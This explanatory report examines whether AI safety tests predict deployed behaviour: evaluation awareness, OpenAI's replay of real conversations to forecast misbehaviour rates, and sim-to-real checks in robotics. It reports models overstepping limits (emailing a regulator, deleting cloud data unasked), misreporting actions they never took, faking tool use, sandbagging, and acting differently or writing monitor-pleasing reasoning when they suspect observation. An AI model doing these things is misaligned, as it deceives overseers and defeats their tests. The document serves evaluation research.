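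### Awareness that models don't mention

A copy of the tested model could recognise nearly every scheming test, but the reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only about a quarter of the runs. Reading the reasoning therefore gives a lower limit on how often a model is aware of being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, compares stated awareness in tests and in deployment, but warns that the absence of such statements is not evidence that the model is unaware. The statements can also be ambiguous. Beam sometimes writes that a user is attempting a jailbreak, which raises its measured awareness on jailbreak tests but may be a sensible thing to notice in real use.

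The rate of spoken awareness for a single model varies widely between tests. Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research put the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at perhaps 1–2% of cases in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, while Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite an Apollo report of up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. Training can also change the rate. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum overview, says that Anthropic accidentally trained Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 against their own reasoning, and suggests that this may have taught them to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor. If so, a newer model with a lower rate of spoken awareness could be recognising tests as often as its predecessor but saying so less.

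Probes can detect a difference between test and deployment prompts in a model's activations even when the model's answers don't reflect it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a model's activations, separated the two kinds of prompt in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Nayan and colleagues found that probes still scored above 0.98 on reworded prompts that had pushed the models' answers below chance. The activations contained information that the models didn't use in their answers, so a high probe score can't show that awareness affected a test result.

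Two experiments with specially trained models looked for unspoken awareness that affects behaviour. The model in *measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* added more type hints (notes in code about kinds of data) when it thought it was in a test. With reasoning turned on, every extra use of type hints came with an explicit remark about the test. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, by contrast, strengthening an internal signal for the test situation made the model behave more as it did in tests, without a proportional increase in remarks. Unspoken awareness can therefore affect behaviour in principle, but neither experiment shows how often it does so in an ordinary model.

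### Evidence that awareness changes behaviour

A model may behave differently in runs where it mentions a test simply because those runs contain more suspicious requests. To find out whether the belief that it is being tested changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to change that belief and keep the task the same. OpenAI and Apollo Research did this in their 2025 study *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* by altering statements about being tested in a model's reasoning. The model took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, less often when its reasoning stated that the run was a test and more often when it stated the opposite. If such a model recognises an ordinary test, its score would make it look safer than it is.

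Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found a much weaker effect in eight open models on four benchmarks. Inserting test-aware sentences partway through the reasoning had almost no effect, and removing them had only a small effect. The two studies used different models and tests, so both results could be right.

In *WARP*, Li, Chew and colleagues collected 4,608 trajectories from six models acting as web-browsing agents on four benchmarks of planted instructions. When asked, the models classed more than half of the trajectories on each benchmark as tests. On one benchmark, DoomArena, telling the models explicitly that the run was a test cut the attack success rate by 10.9 percentage points. A statement of the same length that didn't mention a test had no such effect, so the extra text alone can't explain the drop.

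Awareness could have a larger effect than the cue, because the cue can change only the runs in which the model was not already aware. DoomArena's attacks normally succeeded in 22.3% of runs. If the drop started from that rate, the rate with awareness was about 11.4%. If the model was already aware in half of the normal runs, the rate in the other half must have been about 33.2% to give an average of 22.3%. Awareness would then have prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This calculation assumes that models which recognise a test when asked had also recognised it while working, and that the cue convinced the rest.

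The results of Nayan and colleagues show why the neutral statement matters. The 35 models they tested complied with 18.0% of harmful requests on average, compared with 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Compliance fell whether the added statement implied a test or real use. Nayan and colleagues describe benchmark scores as optimistic, but this comparison doesn't show that the models behave better in tests than in real use.

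Models may also not believe what they are told. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions stated that they were deployed still gave answers indicating that they were being tested 15–55% of the time. In a comparison between "test" and "deployment" prompts, both groups may therefore include many runs in which the model suspects a test.

What a model takes a test to be measuring can matter more than whether it recognises the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined Qwen3-32B's reasoning about harmful requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the request as the user's test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries. The researchers then inserted such thoughts into runs that had none, and 10 of the 11 insertions changed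 compliance in the expected direction.

### When models do worse in the test

Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published an example on 3 November 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real cases from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

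The models' reasoning included mentions of being evaluated in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of production cases. Even the lower production figure is over 250 times the rate that Williams and colleagues found in ordinary chats, so awareness in one kind of real traffic doesn't reliably predict awareness in another. In many test runs, however, the models misjudged the purpose of the test. They succeeded 46.1% of the time overall, 61.3% when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and only 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions planted in what the agent reads.

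A plausible explanation is that a warning in a file or tool reply looks much like a planted instruction. An agent that expects an attack ignores the warning, which would be correct in a prompt-injection test but counts as a failure here. The figures don't prove this, because the cases where models guessed prompt injection may have been harder for other reasons.

Wrong guesses may also explain only part of the gap. If the models had guessed correctly in every run and succeeded at the 61.3% rate, the overall rate would have risen by 15.2 points. That increase could close the smallest gap but not the largest, unless the model with the largest gap guessed wrong far more often than the others. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that six models are too few for firm conclusions and that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately. Some of the gap could therefore come from easier warnings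 in the production cases.

### What awareness does to a score

Suppose that an agent recognises a share $a_{\text{test}}$ of test runs and a share $a_{\text{real}}$ of real tasks as tests, rightly or wrongly. It fails at the rate $f_{\text{aware}}$ when it thinks it is being tested and $f_{\text{unaware}}$ otherwise. If nothing else differs between the settings,

$$f_{\text{test}}-f_{\text{real}}=(a_{\text{test}}-a_{\text{real}})(f_{\text{aware}}-f_{\text{unaware}})$$

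Whether a test understates or overstates the real failure rate depends on whether the agent fails less or more often when it suspects a test. Suppose the office assistant handles 50,000 real tasks a day, suspects a test in 80% of simulated runs and 5% of real tasks, and leaks in 0.4% of tasks when it suspects nothing. If suspicion makes it careful and cuts its leak rate to 0.05%, the simulated leak rate is 0.12%, which predicts 60 leaks a day, but about 191 would occur. If suspicion instead leads it to treat recipients as fictional and raises its leak rate to 1%, the test predicts 440 leaks a day, but only about 215 would occur.

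A clean record also rules out less when the assistant can tell it is being tested. If it recognised 99% of the developer's 1,000 runs as tests, only about ten show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Ten runs without a leak are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a leak rate of up to 26% when the assistant is unsuspecting. The developer also can't identify those ten runs, because the assistant may not have mentioned its suspicions in the others.

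Comparisons between models can still be valid despite these errors if awareness affects every model about equally, and the ranking in OpenAI's warnings study did tend to hold in production. But the gap between test and production results in that study differed by up to 27.2 points between models. A model could therefore lead by 20 points in the test and still do worse than its rival in production, if its gap were near the bottom of the range and its rival's near the top.

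Comparing successive versions of a model can also mislead, because the newer version may fail less often in tests only because it recognises more of them. Suppose a new version of the careful assistant behaves exactly like its predecessor, except that it recognises 95% of simulated runs instead of 60%. Its measured leak rate falls from 0.19% to about 0.07%, with no improvement in real use. OpenAI finds that more capable models are better at spotting artificial environments, so a developer should measure how often each version recognises a test before treating a lower failure rate as progress.

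### Making tests realistic

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three remedies: making tests resemble deployment, reducing the information about tests in the training data, and suppressing awareness inside the model. The second might stop a model from recognising a well-known benchmark, but the model could still recognise a test from two tool replies that contradict each other.

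To measure realism, Anthropic gives a model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asks it to pick out the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks the wrong one. A rate of 50% would mean the model couldn't tell them apart.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to raise this rate in tests where one model, the auditor, invents the scenario and simulates the tools. The auditor drafts four versions of each move. A copy of the model under test criticises them, the auditor revises each one twice, and the copy chooses the version that looks most like real use.

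| Model under test | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

All four improved, but the models still identified most of the tests. In a separate experiment on coding tasks, the researchers ran the model in a real coding scaffold, with the instructions and tool definitions it would have in deployment. Sonnet 4.6's win rate rose from 9% to 21%, but Opus 4.8's rose only from 2% to 3%.

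More realistic tests also drifted away from the behaviour they were designed to examine, especially with GPT-5.5, and revealed different failures. GPT-5.5 had sometimes taken drastic steps that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator, when it found clear evidence of wrongdoing and couldn't reach a human. The realistic versions never included that situation, and its overall score for worrying behaviour fell, while the scores of the other three models rose. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work, often after identifying the problem in its reasoning, and Opus 4.8 claimed to have taken actions that it hadn't.

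These results give the office assistant's developer good reason to include slow, ordinary-looking requests as well as obvious attacks. They don't show that the realistic tests give the right failure rate, because making the tests more realistic changed both the models' awareness of being tested and the tasks they faced. *WARP* has the same difficulty, because its benchmark is more realistic than DoomArena but also uses attacks that adapt to the agent. Its attack success rate was 80.7%, compared with 22.3% for DoomArena.

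### Suppressing awareness inside the model

A developer with access to a model's internals can look for a pattern of activations associated with tests, subtract it and run the test again. This technique, called steering, can show whether awareness of the test was suppressing bad behaviour. But the pattern may also carry information about other things. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried nine steering methods on the open model Kimi K2.5. Only one of the four taken from Anthropic's reports on Claude worked on this model, and it changed harmfulness along with awareness. Another method could raise or lower awareness, but it reduced harm at every strength in either direction.

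A drop in failures under steering could come from the steering itself. A large reduction in spoken awareness is also hard to interpret, because *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that the total can fall while thoughts about a safety test remain as common as before. The company will not deploy the steered model, so that model's failure rate is useful as a warning but can't replace a measurement of the deployed assistant.

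Anthropic accepts that better tests and measurements have not solved the problem. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company's 2026 Risk Report describes test scenarios based on real internal transcripts and run on realistic infrastructure. The company acknowledges that models may still recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, because measures of awareness are imperfect. The Risk Report also considers *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms, for example to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

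Anthropic responds by keeping other lines of argument alongside its behavioural tests. The office assistant's developer can do the same by relying on controls that work whether the model classifies a situation as a test or as real. A bank limit, for example, blocks an oversized payment in either case. A mail server that blocks payroll files from being sent outside the company offers similar protection against leaks, but only for files it can identify.

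## Predicting deployed behaviour by replaying real conversations and tasks

A developer that already runs an agent can use records of the agent's past work as realistic test cases. OpenAI uses such records to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, then checks the forecasts after release. Its researchers call this method *deployment simulation*. Models rarely identify the replayed conversations as tests, but the forecasts can still be badly wrong, and OpenAI has published enough of the failures to show how they go wrong.

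### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure that Williams and colleagues describe has six steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything up to and including each message (the *prefix*) and discard the rest.
2. Give each prefix to the candidate model, the one awaiting release, and have it write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
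4. Add any new kinds to the list and freeze the grading instructions for every category.
5. Use the share of replies that each grader flags as the forecast for that category.
6. After release, run the same graders on real replies from the new model and compare.

If $X$ is the candidate and $Y$ the current model, the forecast for failure category $c$ rests on the assumption

$$r_c(X)\approx r_c(X\to Y)$$

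where $r_c(X\to Y)$ is the failure rate when $X$ continues conversations taken from $Y$, and $r_c(X)$ is the rate once people use $X$ itself. For the office assistant, a prefix might end with last Tuesday's request to "send the March figures to Dana". Nobody has to invent the vague wording or the two Danas in the address book.

The method simulates only one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, adding further turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

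Williams and colleagues studied the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data. They excluded business accounts, programming tools and any conversation with an attachment. They used GPT-5 to grade for 20 categories of failure. Eleven of these cover disallowed content such as harassment, and most of the other nine cover forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

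### How good the forecasts were

Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of the three later models, the predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5×. With this typical error, if the forecast were 15 per 100,000 replies, the real rate would be 10 or 22.5.

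The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some failures are hundreds of times as common as others, and common ones tend to stay common from one model to the next. On the rates that Williams and colleagues list for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88, while simply repeating GPT-5.2's rates gives about 0.87. The median error is about 1.5× for both. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies.

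| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting facts it believes false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

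The first row shows the method at its best, because GPT-5.2's record gave no sign that invented tool results would triple. The method's largest error is in the last row, for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast. A forecast that repeated the old rate would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

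Before seeing the real rates, the researchers registered a test of whether the simulation beat the previous model's rates overall. They scored each forecast $p$ by

$$L(p)=-\frac{1}{N}\bigl[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\bigr]$$

where $K$ of $N$ real replies contained the failure. A lower score means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but worse on average, and the test gave no support for an advantage (p = 0.66). A few common failures dominate that average. The simulation lost most on false facts and calculator hacking, and gained nearly as much on tool results as it lost on false facts. Even without calculator hacking, the previous rates would still have come out slightly ahead.

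The simulation predicted the direction of change more often than OpenAI's difficult-prompt tests, which use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Nine categories have such a test, which gave 27 comparisons across the three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, because none of the models compared had produced any extremist content in the tests. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right in nine and the difficult prompts in seven. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

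The simulation had a smaller error than the previous-rate forecast in eight of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Large changes matter most to a release decision, but nobody knows which categories will have them until after release. Selecting those categories afterwards also biases the comparison against the previous-rate forecast, which by definition is wrong by at least 1.5× in each of them.

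A developer needs to know whether a large change will occur when the simulation predicts one. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least 1.5×, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them. The sample is small, and the paper's own direction scores compare one simulation with another, which removes some of the bias. Still, a company that had seen only the forecasts would have had good reason to hesitate before acting on them.

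### When the researchers made the forecasts

Williams and colleagues made the headline GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome, but they did not make all of them before the model's release. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. After looking, they found two mistakes that had favoured the simulation: one in the calculation for the difficult-prompt tests, and one in a GPT-5.2 rate miscopied as 74 instead of 267.7.

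| Version of the forecasts | Test against previous rates | Test against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but blind to outcomes | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Final, with the mistakes corrected | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The researchers say the last result should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, and they did not significantly beat either alternative. The blind April forecasts are still fair evidence about the improved method, since nobody could have adjusted them to fit the outcomes.

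The audit for new kinds of failure has a shorter record. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a retrospective simulation showed that the method would have revealed it before release. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kinds of misaligned behaviour. The researchers conclude that no such behaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming their audit catches anything that appears at least ten times. That assumption has little support, because it rests on calculator hacking alone, which was fairly common.

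### Where the error came from

A forecast can miss because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate the two by having it continue its own conversations as well as GPT-5.2's:

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

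The left side is the full error. The first factor on the right is the *prefix error*. Its two rates use the same model and simulator and differ only in the source of the conversations. The second factor is the *environment error*, the gap between a model's simulated and real behaviour on its own traffic. The two errors can offset each other. If the simulator halves the rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will match the real rate despite both errors.

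The environment caused most of the largest prediction errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5×. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they used different software from the system that serves ChatGPT, and they have since corrected this. The mismatch could explain the calculator hacking error, since a small difference in how the software offers the browser tool could remove most opportunities for the behaviour.

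The small prefix error is specific to this case, in which GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 served much the same users in much the same product, only a few months apart. Even so, failure rates in the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain part of the weekly variation. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

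Developers can estimate the environment error before release by replaying the current model on its own traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour, with several errors in the second group too large to be noise. OpenAI also compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that any distortion common to both would cancel. From this comparison, it forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. The distortion would not cancel if only the new model had a behaviour that depends on a badly simulated tool.

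OpenAI did not properly complete the sixth step, the check after release, for GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published forecasts but described the method as experimental and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could no longer compare those forecasts fairly with the real rates. Improving the method can therefore leave a developer with less evidence of how accurate its forecasts have been, unless the developer also keeps the old version running long enough to score its forecasts.

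### Replaying an agent's work

Replay is harder for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and services outside the conversation. Rebuilding all of these as they stood is often impossible, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems would be unsafe. Williams and colleagues have GPT-5.4 write the tool replies instead, much as ToolEmu does, but give it four aids:

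- **The original run.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the recorded result, including any temporary failure. This helps less once the new model takes a different route.
- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator can run commands in an isolated copy and return the real output, provided that they need no network or other outside system.
- **A database of past calls and replies.** Examples from other conversations show what a particular tool usually returns.
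- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned.

Recorded tool failures matter because unexpected tool errors often trigger misbehaviour. According to a comment on the forum version of the paper by Williams and colleagues, these errors also lead models to mention being tested, in both real and simulated runs.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 internal coding trajectories from OpenAI employees' work with GPT-5.4 in Codex. GPT-5.5 continued each one from a fixed point. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then had to tell the real ending from the simulated one, as in Anthropic's realism test. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator had all four.

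Replaying an office task would require the mailbox, calendar and supplier records as they were on the day of the task. Read-only access to the bank account could show a balance, but not whether the bank would have accepted a payment that nobody made at the time.

### Why fooling a judge is not enough

A simulator can produce runs that a judge mistakes for real ones and still give the wrong failure rate. Suppose an agent tries to open a restricted folder. A refusal and a list of files are both believable replies, but only the refusal gives the agent a reason to look for someone else's password. If the simulator grants access too often, every run may look natural while the test misses the most worrying behaviour.

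Rare failures also barely affect the judge's score. In the GPT-5.5 tests, OpenAI rated 0.01% of the replayed runs at its second-highest level of severity. A simulator that eliminated all of those failures would change one run in 10,000, and its score would fall by only 0.005 percentage points even if the judge spotted every changed run.

The score also depends on the judge. The researchers spent eight rounds alternately improving the simulator's instructions and the judge's. When OpenAI later used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge of its own replayed runs, the simulated ending won only 42% of the time. This may be because the judge was better, but the model under test had also changed. In the original experiment, 50% is not quite the right target because GPT-5.4 produced the real endings and GPT-5.5 the simulated ones, and two models that behave differently should produce different endings even with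 perfect tools.

Comparing failure rates is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 continued its own coding sessions, OpenAI found rates that matched real use "just about, within error bars". This is easier than forecasting a new model's behaviour, because the simulation can return the recorded replies whenever the model repeats its earlier tool calls. In the test closest to a real forecast, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use. However, some of the replayed sessions came from an almost finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and a developer would not have such sessions for a model that nobody had used yet.

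OpenAI still uses the method to compare models. It reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Like other simulated comparisons, this one doesn't establish how often either model misbehaves when customers use it.

### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's traffic, so OpenAI tested whether WildChat could stand in for it. WildChat contains conversations that people agreed to share in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of them. Forecasts based on these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better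 63.9% of the time, somewhat more often than chance.

Those averages come from the paper. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report an average error of roughly 3× in a companion post from OpenAI, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, where they included additional models. In that post, 95% of forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so for a forecast of 20 failures per 100,000 replies, the real rate could be anywhere from about two to 220.

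The method did much worse on six categories that the post links to agents, including false claims about tools and about finished work. Errors there were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. That figure can't be the same kind of average as the 3.6× that the post reports across all eight misalignment categories, since six of the eight are the agent-related ones and an error factor is never below 1. A few categories with almost no recorded failures could produce such a large number. The figure is safer to read as a sign that WildChat predicts these failures badly than as a correction factor.

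The weakness is unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to that in deployment, so replaying old conversations can sometimes show how a new model tends to behave.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to detect dishonesty. In the paper, withholding this reasoning from the graders raised the average error for misalignment categories from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that could be due to chance. In the post, accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

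Sheahan and Carroll then ranked 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). This agreement doesn't establish that either test is accurate in deployment, because OpenAI has no access to its competitors' traffic and so couldn't check the rankings against it. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may mainly reflect ordinary faults such as overcompliance and invented facts. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

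### What replay cannot reach

Old conversations contain only what people asked of the old model. If the next version of the office assistant can sign contracts, replaying past requests will not test how it does so. Employees may also start giving the assistant disputed invoices once they trust it with routine ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured.

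OpenAI also does not expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. At 50,000 tasks a day, a failure at that rate would still occur every four days, which is tolerable if the failure is a badly written email but not if it is a ruinous payment.

Replay can't reveal which failures a grader misses either, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the deployment rate used to check it. If the grader misses four in five leaks through shared links both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate while the real number of such leaks is five times as high.

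All the results described here come from OpenAI, which owned the conversations, wrote the grading instructions and scored its own forecasts. The work is more credible because OpenAI registered its predictions and disclosed unfavourable corrections, but that doesn't replace a test by another developer on different traffic. Williams and colleagues encourage other laboratories to measure how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour.

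A company that uses an office assistant is better placed than most outsiders to predict how a new model will behave, because it has records of its own tasks. Before switching models, it could replay 200,000 of those tasks, or four days' worth, with the new model to forecast its behaviour, and then check the forecast against the first weeks of real use. A company adopting its first assistant has no such records, so it would have to start from requests that employees had sent to one another. It could not know beforehand how differently they would write to a machine.

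## Simulation evidence in robotics and automated driving

Robotics researchers can check a simulator more directly than most software developers can. They build a software copy of a real room, run the same policy on the same task in both, and compare how often the robot succeeds. These comparisons show that a simulator can rank policies well but still get their failure rates wrong, and that a simulator that is accurate for one group of policies may not be accurate for another. Makers of automated vehicles use similar checks, which UN rules adopted in 2026 require.

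### Measuring agreement

To test a simulator, researchers usually run several policies in both settings and compare the results. If policy $i$ succeeds at the rate $R_i$ in reality and $S_i$ in simulation, and bars denote averages over policies, the most common measure is the Pearson correlation:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(S_i-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)^2}}$$

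The Pearson correlation $r$ between policies' simulated and real success rates is 1 when the pairs of rates lie on a rising straight line and near 0 when they have no linear relation. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out two weaknesses of this measure. $r$ is lower when the relation is curved, even if the simulator ranks every policy correctly. When the policies are about equally good, small chance differences in the real trials can change $r$ drastically.

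Li, Hsu and colleagues therefore add a measure of how costly the ranking mistakes are, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\bigl[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\bigr]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each of the $N$ policies, the formula takes the largest gap in real performance between that policy and any policy the simulator misorders it with, then averages these gaps over all $N$ policies. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 78% and 50% of real trials. A simulator that swaps the first two has an MMRV of 0.013, and one that swaps the last two has an MMRV of 0.187. Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order, is 0.5 for both.

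Neither $r$ nor MMRV measures whether simulated failure rates match real ones. If three versions of the office assistant leak in 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8% of real tasks, and in 0.02%, 0.04% and 0.08% of simulated tasks, then $r$ is 1 and MMRV is 0. At 50,000 tasks a day, the company would correctly choose the first version, but it would expect 10 leaks a day when the actual number would be 100.

### Robots that slid along walls

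In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested Habitat, a simulator used for a public navigation contest. They scanned a laboratory room with cardboard obstacles in three arrangements, then had nine navigation models drive a small wheeled robot between marked points, both in the room and in its simulated copy. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, while the 405 simulated runs took under a minute.

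With the contest's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly every model succeeded almost all the time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. Part of the reason was that models had learned to take shortcuts by sliding along obstacles in simulation, whereas the real robot stopped when it hit one.

Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with sliding off and no movement error, raised the correlation to 0.844. For a score that also rewards short paths, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of model pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from nine out of 36 to five.

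Kadian and colleagues chose the settings and measured the improvement on the same nine models in the same room, so the improved figure is probably too favourable. Even without that problem, a correlation of 0.844 from nine models has a 95% interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.97. The sliding fix has a physical explanation, which makes it more convincing than the correlation alone would. The movement setting is more doubtful because real robots do move inexactly. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of those errors was wrong.

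The office simulator's mail server, which accepts any address, similarly lets an assistant get away with guessing.

### Whether agreement lasts

Li, Hsu and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing robot arm policies trained on real data. They adjusted the simulated joints until the arm followed recorded movements, placed photographs of the real background behind the scene, and matched the colours of the objects and the arm. Across six policies and three types of task, the average correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.924. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), a measure of ranking errors where lower is better, averaged 0.056. Scoring the policies by how closely their actions matched recorded ones, without running a simulation, gave a correlation of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375.

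The researchers also tested a prediction that they had not fitted the simulator to match. In SIMPLER, a policy called Octo-Base never picked up a can with the arm in its original colours, but succeeded in 29.3% of trials with one of the corrected versions. A second policy was less sensitive to the change. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance again fell more than the second policy's. This is stronger evidence for the simulator than a high correlation on scenes that they had adjusted to look right.

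A year later, *AutoEval* (2025) found that SIMPLER's accuracy depended on the policy. One newer policy, Open-π0, did very badly at putting a toy eggplant in a sink in simulation but usually succeeded in the real world. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators using five recent vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It used up to nine matched tabletop tasks and varied the lighting, layout, wording and objects. The table gives averages over these variations.

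| Simulator | Pearson correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after brief training of the policies in it | 0.878 | 0.015 |

SIMPLER's drop from 0.924 to 0.402 can't be attributed to ageing alone, because the tasks also differed and SIMPLER had no version of the test with unfamiliar objects. The real-world results were also noisy, with only five trials for each combination of policy, task and variation. Even pooled over nine tasks, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way for a policy that succeeds half the time.

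The study also checked which changes hurt the policies' performance most. On the real robot and in REALM, it was unfamiliar objects, but in VLA-Arena it was changes of layout. A developer using VLA-Arena might work on the wrong weakness. Training the policies further in the simulator did not always bring the results closer to those on the real robot. With 20 demonstrations per task, REALM matched the real pattern of weaknesses less well than with no extra training, probably because the policies had adapted too closely to its simple scenes.

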